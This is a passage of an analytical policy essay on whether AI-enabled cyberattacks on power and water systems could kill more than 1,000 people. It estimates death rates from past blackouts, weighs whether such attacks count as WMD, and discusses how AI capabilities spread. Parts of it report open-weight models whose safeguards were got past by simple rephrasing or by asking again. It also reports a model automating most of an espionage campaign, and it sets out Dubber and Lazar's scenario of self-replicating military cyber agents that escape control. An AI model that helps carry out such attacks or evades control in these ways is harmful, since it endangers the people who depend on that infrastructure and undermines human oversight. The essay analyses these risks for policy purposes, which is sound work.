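Nobody has established that AI was used in the attacks that had physical effects. The water attacks didn't need it. Paganini describes intruders who reached controllers that utilities had left on the internet, often with default or weak passwords, and changed the settings. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* links the AI-generated scripts to a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks. That makes a connection plausible but doesn't show that AI helped with the attacks in Minnesota.

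AI's role in stealing data is much clearer. In one campaign that Microsoft attributed to a group aligned with the Chinese state, AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to The Hacker News. CISA says such tools speed up familiar techniques and let attackers target more organisations at once.

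Tests suggest that the newest models could do more than attackers have done so far. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated network, without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards but had not deliberately left a way into the network. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result is strong evidence about the first step of an attack, breaking into a network, but the test involved no pumps or generators.

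AI probably helps with the second link too. A security specialist told Axios that attackers once had to obtain an industrial controller or study its manuals before they could target it, and others said AI has reduced the time, cost and expertise this takes. AI doesn't change how a relief valve works or whether a town has someone who can open it by hand. In the model of expected deaths, AI mainly raises the number of capable groups and their chance of success.

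It could also raise the deaths per attack by letting one group attack hundreds of utilities on the same day. Repair crews, spare parts and emergency generators sufficient for one town would then have to serve a whole region. The Minnesota attack was a small example of simultaneous intrusions, and the state's utilities coped.

### An estimate from real blackouts

No cyberattack has caused a long blackout, so the best evidence on how many people one would kill comes from blackouts with other causes. Three of these blackouts have usable estimates of excess deaths. Dividing each estimate by the number of people who lost power and by the number of days they went without it gives a death rate that can be applied to a hypothetical attack.

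The blackout of August 14, 2003, left about 8 million people in New York City without power, most for roughly a day. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths, or about 11 per million people per day. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the additional deaths were from disease.

In February 2021, a winter storm shut down much of the Texas grid. A University of Houston survey found that 69% of people in the area the grid serves lost power, for an average of 42 hours. That is about 18 million people, so the outage totaled about 31.5 million person-days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. BuzzFeed's estimate works out to 22 deaths per million person-days without power, and the state's count works out to 8.

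Hurricane Maria cut power to all 3.3 million people in Puerto Rico in September 2017. A household survey by Harvard researchers found that homes went without electricity for an average of 84 days before the end of that year. The government's official death toll was 64 until researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months. Spread over the 84 days, that is about 11 deaths per million people per day. This rate is slightly too high because some homes still had no power in January, which the 84 days don't include.

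| Blackout | People without power | Average time | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | About 1 day | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | About 18 million | 42 hours | 702 | 22 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 84 days | 2,975 | 11 |

The rates from New York and Puerto Rico agree partly by luck. Maria also flooded homes, blocked roads and closed clinics, and the storm in Texas would have killed some people even without the power cuts. An attack on a mild spring day would not come with these other dangers, so these rates are probably too high for it. But an attacker could wait for a heatwave or a cold spell, when losing power is most dangerous.

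Suppose that hackers cut off power to a region of 10 million people. At 11 to 22 deaths per million per day, the result would be:

| Duration | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 28–55 |
| 1 day | 110–220 |
| 1 week | 770–1,540 |
| 4 weeks | 3,080–6,160 |

The attack would pass 1,000 deaths after between four and a half and nine days. A blackout that left 2 million people without power for two weeks would kill about 300 to 600. In Ukraine in 2015, 225,000 customers lost power. If each was a household of two or three people and all went six hours without power, the expected toll was between one and four deaths, too few to notice in the statistics. Reaching 1,000 would take a blackout several hundred times as large, measured in person-hours without power.

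The death rate is unlikely to stay constant in a long blackout. It could fall because some people who depend on medical equipment at home die early, and others learn to manage or move away. But hospital generators also run out of fuel, water pumps stop and pharmacies run out of medicine, which could raise it. The table is therefore most reliable for blackouts lasting between a day and a week, and the four-week figures could be too high or too low by a large factor.

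Deaths from the loss of clean water are harder to estimate, but one accident indicates the scale. In 1993 a parasite got through a treatment plant in Milwaukee and made about 400,000 people ill. More than 50 died, most of them people with AIDS, which then had no effective treatment. An attack that contaminated a large city's water for days could plausibly do as much harm. Shutting the plant down, as happened in Braham, is less dangerous, because people notice dry taps and can drink bottled water.

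### Scenarios of a much larger attack

In Axios' *The Big One*, seven former officials and security experts describe the AI-enabled attacks that worry them most. They give no death figures, but the rates above allow rough estimates.

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, fears that someone could ask an AI model to find vulnerable hospitals and try to knock them offline. At the rate from the ransomware studies, an attack on 100 hospitals would kill between 26 and 41 Medicare patients, and perhaps twice as many people in all. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because an attacker has little reason to use up its best methods on everything at once. If he is right, most major attacks would kill far fewer than 1,000 people.

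Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, worries that attackers could turn off the power and also disable the backup systems. Such an attack would be more serious because it would lengthen the blackout and, if hospital generators also failed, raise the daily death rate.

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes the largest scenario, in which power, banking, telephones and flights fail across the United States in 2030. If all 340 million Americans lost power, the blackout rates imply about 3,700 to 7,500 deaths in a day and 26,000 to 52,000 in a week. But the country has more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, according to the article. An attacker would have to bring down all three grids and stop engineers from restarting them, and no one has come close to doing this to even one grid.

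The number of deaths in these scenarios depends most on how long the power stays off. Engineers can restart an undamaged grid within hours or days, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year. In a 2007 test for the US government, engineers destroyed a diesel generator by sending commands over a network, so a cyberattack can do lasting damage to grid equipment. Destroying hundreds of generators and transformers of different designs would be far harder. AI could speed up the necessary research, which is probably the strongest reason to think the danger is greater than past attacks indicate.

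Estimates for a blackout lasting months are close to guesswork. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress that 90% of Americans dying within a year was in the correct range, though he was discussing a nuclear explosion high above the country rather than hacking. Extending the lower blackout rate to a year gives about 1.4 million deaths, or 0.4% of the population. That could be much too low, because a country entirely without power might not get the food, fuel and repair crews that Puerto Rico received from outside. Graham's figure assumes that almost nobody could restore power or bring in food for a year.

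Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain of the experts Axios asked. He expects an attack on an unprecedented scale, perhaps within one year or five. A cyberattack that cut power to a million people for a day would cause the largest blackout by hackers so far, and would probably kill between 11 and 22 people.

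## Deciding whether such cyberattacks are weapons of mass destruction

A cyberattack that blacked out a large region for two weeks could kill more than 1,000 people, but most definitions of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) would not cover it. American officers and scholars have argued for two decades about whether they should. The classification has practical consequences because governments treat WMD differently from other weapons. It is a separate question from how dangerous cyberattacks are, though people tend to confuse the two.

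### The case for inclusion

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The National Military Strategy of the United States of America* (2004) widened the category to "weapons of mass destruction or effect", a new term. According to a footnote, it covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and enhanced high-explosive weapons, along with others that rely more on disruption than on physical destruction. One example is a cyberattack on US commercial computer systems, which might have a greater "economic or psychological effect" than a small release of a lethal agent.

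That may well be true, but it compares only financial damage and fear. The NotPetya malware cost far more than the sarin attack in Tokyo but caused no confirmed deaths. The 2004 phrase is therefore no reason to expect mass death from hacking.

General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, raised the idea again at a symposium on WMD in September 2020, saying that a catastrophic cyberattack "could be looked at as a weapon of mass destruction" (Garamone, 2020, *Vice Chairman Discusses Weapons of Mass Destruction at Symposium*). He was classifying the attack by its result, so any tool would qualify if it did enough harm. The remark shows that a senior officer took the possibility seriously, but he gave no figure for how much harm would count as catastrophic.

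The most detailed argument comes from Benjamin Hatch, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who was studying at the Air War College. Hatch (2018) would classify only those cyber weapons that somebody has designed to cause mass casualties or mass destruction, and would leave the rest as ordinary military tools. He borrows three conditions from Al Mauroni, a WMD specialist at the college:

- Its makers designed it as a weapon.
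- It can cause more than 1,000 deaths or injuries at a single point in time and space.
- International conventions define it as a special category of weapon.

Hatch cites Stuxnet as code designed to destroy equipment. For casualties, he relies on three examples from a Pentagon manual on the law of war, in which a cyber operation triggers a nuclear meltdown, opens a dam above a populated area, or disables air traffic control so that planes crash. He admits no convention on cyber weapons exists, but thinks international talks meet the spirit of the last condition. In 2013, a United Nations group of experts agreed that international law applies to cyberspace.

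No single weapon in his article meets all three conditions. Stuxnet was real but hurt nobody, and the meltdown, the flood and the plane crashes are hypothetical. The United Nations report offers little support either, because agreeing that existing law covers hacking is almost the opposite of making hacking a special category.

The casualty condition also produces odd results. People in a long blackout die over many days and across a whole region, so even 5,000 deaths might not count as happening "at a single point in time and space". But a toxic leak that sent 1,001 people to hospital would meet the condition even if they all recovered.

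Hatch expects the classification to help deter attacks. Under a policy he calls "Attributed Response Assured", the United States would promise to respond to any cyberattack that caused mass casualties, once it knew who was responsible. He also proposes an international coalition modelled on the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003. About 60 countries supported that initiative, which intercepted WMD-related shipments at least 11 times in two years.

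The United States could get most of these benefits without the label. A president can threaten to retaliate for 1,000 deaths whatever the weapon is called. The shipping coalition is also a poor model, because its members searched cargo, and an attacker can send code abroad without shipping anything. Hatch acknowledges that a 2014 paper from the National Defense University found no advantages in the classification and warned that it could restrict American cyber operations too early.

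### The case against

Nine months after hosting Hyten's speech, the university's WMD center published a fuller rejection. *Cyber Threats and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Smith, 2021) gives the center's view that classifying cyber threats as WMD is neither warranted nor advantageous for the United States "at this time".

One of Shane Smith's reasons for not counting cyber weapons as weapons of mass destruction is that nobody has shown them to be lethal on a large scale. This is still true, since no known cyberattack has killed even 50 people. But a weapon can belong to the category without such a record. The United Nations included radioactive material weapons in 1948, and no attack with one has caused mass death since.

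The death toll may also be low partly because some attackers tried not to kill anyone. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, describe a 2022 cyberattack on an Iranian steel mill, which they attribute to Israel. The attack spilled molten steel and started a fire, but the attackers first used security cameras to check that the floor was clear. Less careful attackers might have killed workers, though probably not hundreds.

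Smith also points out that cyberattacks harm people through second- and third-order effects, such as the loss of clean water. This is a good reason to think they kill less reliably and leave defenders more time to respond, but deaths in a blackout still count as much as deaths from poisoning.

A more persuasive reason is that ordinary explosives can have the same effects. A bomb can breach a dam or destroy a transformer, and soldiers and diplomats don't usually call such a bomb a WMD, although American criminal law does. To be consistent, they shouldn't use the term for software that does the same damage.

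Smith adds that states have no agreed international law on the subject. This makes cyber weapons harder to classify today, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous they are, and governments could still agree on a law. Chemical weapons had killed tens of thousands of people before a treaty banned their possession in the 1990s.

Finally, Smith warns against diluting the category. Governments single out a few weapons partly so that anyone who uses one faces exceptional condemnation, and a long list would make this harder. A Pentagon-sponsored report described in The Washington Times (2012) already counted cyber, electronic and financial attacks among the new mass-destruction threats to the United States. If the category includes both sarin and an attack on a stock exchange, knowing that a weapon belongs to it gives little indication of how many people could die.

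Smith compares a cyber weapon to a missile, which is a WMD threat only when it carries a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead. On this view, code should be classified by the effect it causes.

Smith thinks cyber threats and WMD overlap at five points. The comparison works well for one of them, attacks on chemical and nuclear plants, because the dangerous material is already in place. Hackers who made a plant release toxic gas over a town would be using software to deliver poison. A court might even decide that they had used a chemical weapon, since the Chemical Weapons Convention defines such weapons by purpose. A radioactive release from a nuclear plant would have effects similar to those of a radiological weapon.

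Attacks on power and water systems are harder to fit into the comparison. A blackout kills by depriving people of something they need, and it has no equivalent of a warhead. By Smith's test, causing one would never count as a WMD attack, however many people died.

### What AI changes

Of these arguments, AI most weakens the one about explosives. To bomb 100 substations, a group would need people and explosives at 100 places, and the police might catch them after the first few bombings. Hackers can reach many sites from one room. Cilluffo and Nicholas anticipated this in *cyberstrategy two point oh*, writing that a "weapon of mass effect" could consist of several smaller attacks that together cause massive disruption.

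Skilled labour used to limit such cyberattacks, since somebody had to study each target. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude had automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. CBINEWS, a Chinese trade publication, describes a campaign in July 2026 in which attackers used open-source AI agents to break into at least seven energy companies. The attackers stole data and passwords, but cutting off electricity would have taken several more steps.

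AI may also increase the number of capable attackers. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks attackers can now have an AI agent learn industrial control systems for them. Having more attackers would lead to more attempts but wouldn't by itself make any one attack deadlier, so it does little to answer Smith's doubts about lethality.

Speed matters if attackers can break things faster than crews can repair them. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the "velocity of attack" with the "velocity of recovery". Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers disable ten substations a day, each serving 50,000 people. Crews who could restore ten a day would prevent a backlog, but if they restore only eight, 60 substations will be out of service after 30 days. The daily totals add up to 46.5 million person-days without power, which would mean about 510 to 1,020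 deaths at the rates from past blackouts.

The example is useful for thinking about long outages, but it assumes that attackers never run out of reachable targets. Crews who have lost a substation twice will probably disconnect its controls from the network and run it by hand. An attack that destroyed large transformers, which take far longer to replace, would be more serious.

Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to turn cyber tools into strategic weapons, which they define by lasting effects on a country's vital interests that are strong enough to influence its government. This standard differs from mass death, since a government might give in to an attack that emptied its banks and killed nobody. They acknowledge that no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign is publicly known.

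Defenders have the same technology. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 68%. Bahrami and colleagues still think attackers have the advantage for now, because they need only one way in and can deploy new tools without waiting for approval. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly predicts that attackers will lead in the near term and expresses hope that defences will scale better later.

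AI strengthens Smith's warning about dilution. Security companies use AI agents to look for the same weaknesses that attackers exploit. If "WMD" covered every agent able to break into a water company, it would cover tools that water companies need to protect themselves.

### Military AI cyber agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the strongest recent case that such cyberattacks could be catastrophic. Dubber and Lazar, researchers at the Australian National University, consider AI systems that could plan and carry out cyber operations without human help. They define a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would cause "enormous losses", and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of the scale of such events.

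Dubber and Lazar first consider whether such attacks are feasible. A standard model divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final goal. They find that AI tools can already complete every stage except the last with little or no help. The remaining problem is mostly combining these tools into a reliable system.

They say states would build one to coerce other countries by threatening their electricity, fuel and water. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. Rivalry could lead states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

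Replication is the crucial step. A cyber agent could copy itself to computers around the world, divide its work among the copies and replace any that defenders deleted, so nobody could be sure of having found them all. A military robot that escapes control, by contrast, eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition.

Dubber and Lazar answer two technical objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile. They reply that computer networks follow clear rules and are easier to navigate than a battlefield. Even the simple WannaCry and NotPetya programs caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. The second objection is that defenders would notice such large programs being copied. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without being promptly detected.

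Part of their argument looks stronger now than it did in 2025. CBINEWS reports that researchers at the University of Toronto used an open-weight model to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm found known flaws in a test network, adapted to what it encountered and moved from machine to machine.

A program can be widespread and hard to remove without killing many people. Dubber and Lazar give no estimate of deaths. The operation they describe in most detail destroys a country's voter records, which would badly damage an election but not injure anyone. They also say there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

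Their own standard of catastrophe, 200,000 deaths, is very hard to meet. At the blackout death rates used earlier, all 340 million Americans would have to go without power for roughly 27 to 53 days. Those rates could be much too low for a national blackout, but an attacker would still have to cause one and prevent engineers from restoring power.

Replication might prolong an outage, since the agent could keep returning. However, the agent could not reach equipment that crews had disconnected and were running by hand, as they did in Ukraine and Minnesota. Dubber and Lazar recommend preserving crews' ability to do this. Manual operation would help much less if the agent had already wrecked the equipment.

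Dubber and Lazar are also mainly concerned with loss of control. A government that sends an agent against a neighbour's power grid is misusing AI. If the agent then spreads to hospitals in a third country against orders, that harm is not strictly misuse, though the government would still bear much of the blame. Dubber and Lazar give good reasons to study and prepare for this danger, but they don't establish that mass death is likely.

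### What the label would change

Adding cyber weapons to the American WMD statute would let prosecutors charge hackers under a law that applies even if no one is harmed. This might change little in the worst cases, because US computer-crime law already allows a life sentence for some attacks in which the hacker knowingly or recklessly causes death. But it could make a large difference in minor cases. For example, a teenager who tampered with a small town's water controls could face a WMD charge if the amended statute were loosely worded.

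Calling such cyberattacks weapons of mass destruction would create few treaty duties by itself. States have banned chemical and biological weapons through separate agreements, and neither covers software. A few treaties do use the general term, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A broad reading of that treaty might lead to arguments about code stored on satellites.

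Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on cyber weapons would work, although some supporters might hope that the label would lead to a new treaty on the nuclear model. Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable. A state that shows inspectors the software flaw its weapon exploits makes the weapon useless, because others can then repair the flaw. Stolen code also spreads quickly, as it did after a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency.

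The effect on threats of war could be more dangerous. The 2004 strategy said that the United States might have to strike first in self-defence because of the danger from adversaries, especially those with "weapons of mass destruction or effect". Many governments have hackers who can disrupt commercial computer systems, so applying this reasoning literally to hacking could make them possible targets.

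Nuclear threats are also possible. Bahrami and colleagues note that in 2022 the United States declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage". A WMD label for cyberattacks might make such a threat more credible. It would also make the consequences of blaming the wrong country more serious, and that mistake is a real danger when the evidence is as inconclusive as it was after the Minnesota attacks.

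The label would probably affect budgets first. Hatch expects it to bring planning, training and equipment for dealing with a mass-casualty cyberattack. Lu (2015), in *Cyber Attacks The New WMD Challenge to the Interagency*, calls cyber "the new weapon of mass destruction (WMD) threat" and says meeting it will take resources from across the government. Money would help, but WMD programmes tend to pay for detectors, protective suits and decontamination, which would not protect a water company whose controllers still have their default passwords.

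### Mass casualties without a WMD

Smith has the better argument on classification. Existing law and diplomacy can deal with most destructive hacking, and calling it a weapon of mass destruction would add confusion and some risk of war. A cyberattack that deliberately releases poison or radioactive material is a reasonable exception, because the released material is what would kill people.

Excluding cyberattacks from the category of weapons of mass destruction does not settle whether they could kill many people. The September 11 attackers killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners, which are not on any list of WMD. Nerve agent is a WMD even when an assassin uses a small amount that may kill only one person.

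| Attack | WMD by the usual definitions? | More than 1,000 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Nagasaki | Yes | Yes |
| Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | Yes | No |
| September 11 attacks | No | Yes |
| Ransomware attack on one hospital | No | No |
| Hypothetical cyberattack that cuts off power to 10 million people for two weeks | No | Probably |

Officials who accept Smith's conclusion could wrongly leave the last attack in the table out of their plans for mass casualties. At the death rates from past blackouts, it would kill about 1,500 to 3,100 people. Whether anyone could carry it out and how much AI would help depend on the engineering and the attackers, not on how weapons of mass destruction are defined.

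## Comparing how AI capabilities spread with how weapons spread

The number of groups that could attempt a two-week blackout depends partly on how soon they can get AI models with the necessary skills. AI spreads differently from nuclear weapons, which few actors acquired because material was scarce and most lacked a motive, and from toxic chemicals, which spread around the world through industry.

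In their June 2025 article, Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University, give three reasons why the nuclear comparison fails. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no essential input that suppliers can withhold, as they can enriched uranium. And its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a state either has the bomb or doesn't. Horowitz and Kahn were writing mostly about states, so each reason needs to be tested separately for people or groups who want to do harm.

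### Civilian value

Restricting AI would affect much more of the economy than restricting nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phone without a signal. A broad ban on downloadable models would also take away this tool.

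The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists defends the idea that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, though Röhrlich disputes it. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States has pursued such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. The line is less clear in practice, since France separates plutonium to make fuel for civilian reactors. Still, bomb-grade enrichment and plutonium separation are physical activities that inspectors can look for. AI has no equivalent, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user then repairs or exploits it.

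Horowitz and Kahn doubt that AI deserves special treatment as a route to weapons of mass destruction. They point out that having more people with physics doctorates also makes it easier for a country to get such weapons, yet governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. This comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because a doctorate takes years, and a physicist whom a terrorist group approaches can refuse or call the police. By contrast, thousands of people can use copies of the same model in the same week, and running one on a private computer doesn't alert anyone.

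### Value that rises by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that acquiring AI is quite unlike acquiring nuclear weapons. Even a crude, outdated nuclear weapon transforms a state's position in the world, while an AI model that led the field two years ago gives a state little advantage over rivals with newer models.

The argument holds for rivalry between states, but it matters less for misuse. A terrorist group needs only a model that is good enough for a particular task, even if others have better ones, and the release of better models doesn't make that one any worse. An old model becomes less dangerous only when defenders fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

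### Chips and uranium

A chokepoint is an input that a weapon needs and that few suppliers control, such as enriched uranium. The closest thing in AI is computing power, which comes from advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips have four properties that make them suitable for control:

- Outsiders can detect large-scale training, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
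- Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to somebody, because chips are physical objects.
- Officials can measure computing power and report it.
- Only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making the chips.

Horowitz and Kahn accept the last of these, at least for now. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most cutting-edge chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. The finished chips are also concentrated, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

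But Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this is enough. They cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China, expect Chinese companies to learn to make advanced chips, and note that better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Better algorithms are the most serious problem for treating chips like uranium. The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on physics and changes little, so the IAEA can keep the same 25-kilogram threshold, but a limit on chips would have to keep falling. To use invented numbers, if training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10,000 chips today and that number falls by two-thirds each year, it will take about 120 in four years.

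Inspectors would also have to check any agreed limit. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) looks for lessons in more than 50 years of international nuclear verification under more than a dozen agreements. He concentrates on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because verification seems relatively manageable there. This focus is sensible for a treaty between great powers, but it leaves out people who download a finished model, who are the main concern for misuse.

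Sastry and colleagues also concede that it is much harder to restrict access to trained models, data and algorithms than to chips. Counting chips can therefore help governments control who trains new frontier models, but it does little to control who uses existing ones.

### Copying a model

If somebody steals 25 kilograms of uranium from a plant, inspectors who weigh the stock may notice that it is missing. Copying an AI model's parameters leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to notice. Sarin is also used up in an attack, so a group that wants to carry out a second attack has to make more, but it can use the same model for any number of attacks.

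A thief has to break into the developer's computers to get a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight one. A developer that publishes a model's parameters also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model is dangerous. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo the training. The US standards agency NIST (2026) likewise says that people who run such models themselves can get round the safeguards.

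Some developers' safeguards are very easy to get past. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had similar results with other open-weight models. Its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of a hacking task by asking again a few times.

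Copying also makes inspection harder. Enrichment plants and large data centres are big enough to find, but a private computer that holds a copy of a model looks like any other from the outside.

### Private owners

Governments had strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons to themselves. But Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available.

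One company's caution has limited effect if its competitors are less careful. In August 2026, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It withheld the weights for two weeks because of the risk of cyberattacks, then let anyone download them. No treaty required this delay. American companies also publish powerful models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights and decided against it.

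### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why control gets harder over time. She distinguishes the frontier, which is whatever the best models can do at a given date, from a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more every year. A fixed capability may be extremely expensive for the first company that develops it, but the cost of matching it then drops quickly.

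Misuse mostly requires a fixed level of capability, so a model that can help someone cause a disaster can still do so when better models exist elsewhere. Toner thinks export controls could reduce the number of countries or companies that can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but are useless for stopping a person from putting eight chips in a basement.

She asks readers to imagine that technological advances keep reducing how much uranium a small nuclear weapon needs and how enriched it must be. Inspectors would at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. If the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 300 grams after four years and less than 4 grams after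 eight.

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding parameters and building safeguards into the models. She broadly agrees with them about the danger, including that one attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she argues that their controls would not work for more than a couple of years, and would damage freedom in the meantime.

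The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a capability costs $100 million when it first appears, and that a small group could afford $10,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, and the time this takes is

years = log(10,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The group has to wait four years if the cost falls tenfold a year, and about 8.4 years if it falls threefold. These rates are invented, and even the faster one would give governments some time to prepare.

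AISI has measured how much the price of using a model falls. It looked at cybersecurity tasks that an older closed model and a newer open-weight model both solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Time between releases | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 4 months | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 5 months | 45 times |

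If costs kept falling at the first of these rates, they would fall by a factor of 10,000 in about three and a half years, or in about one year at the second rate. Both forecasts are unreliable, because each rate comes from a single pair of models, and companies may set prices well above or below their costs. But even the smaller fall, which took four months, is within the two- to fivefold range that Robert McNamara feared for the cost of nuclear weapons over a much longer period.

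These are also prices for using a model, not training one. In practice, a group can wait for somebody else to spend the $100 million on training and publish the model, then pay only for the computers to run it. The invented example assumes that the group has to train its own. It is therefore more useful to measure how long the group would have to wait.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first closed model that matched its score on a set of tests. The latest figures, from December 3, 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

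The lag of open-weight models depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its parameters were released on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

Other groups have found lags of about four to eight months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, produced the longest 2026 estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag for models released since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's estimate for hacking skills alone.

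| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
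| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8–10 months on tests whose questions are private but only 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap. All of these estimates start from the date a closed model is released. As Raschka points out, companies may have had equally good models for some time before that, so the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability may be longer than the table shows.

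AISI put the lag of open-weight models in cyber skills at 6–10 months through most of 2025, so that gap appears to have narrowed. The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI estimated it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and several of the leading open-weight models since 2024 have come out two to six months behind. Even a steady lag undermines plans that rely on capabilities staying scarce, because the frontier keeps moving. By mid-2027, anyone will probably be able to download a model that can do what only the best closed models can do now.

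An average can also hide sudden jumps. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. But GLM-5.3 was publicly released in August, only four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete attacks without help.

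People can download the largest open-weight models, but running them takes expensive servers, which most people would have to rent. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the capabilities of frontier models within a year or less. Toner had assumed that this often takes a couple of years. Once these smaller models catch up, a user can run those capabilities at home without a cloud company, which might notice suspicious activity.

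AISI warns that its results don't apply to skills other than hacking. A lag of four to seven months in cyber skills is therefore weak evidence of how soon open-weight models will match the best closed ones in biology.

### Using the same capability to repair flaws

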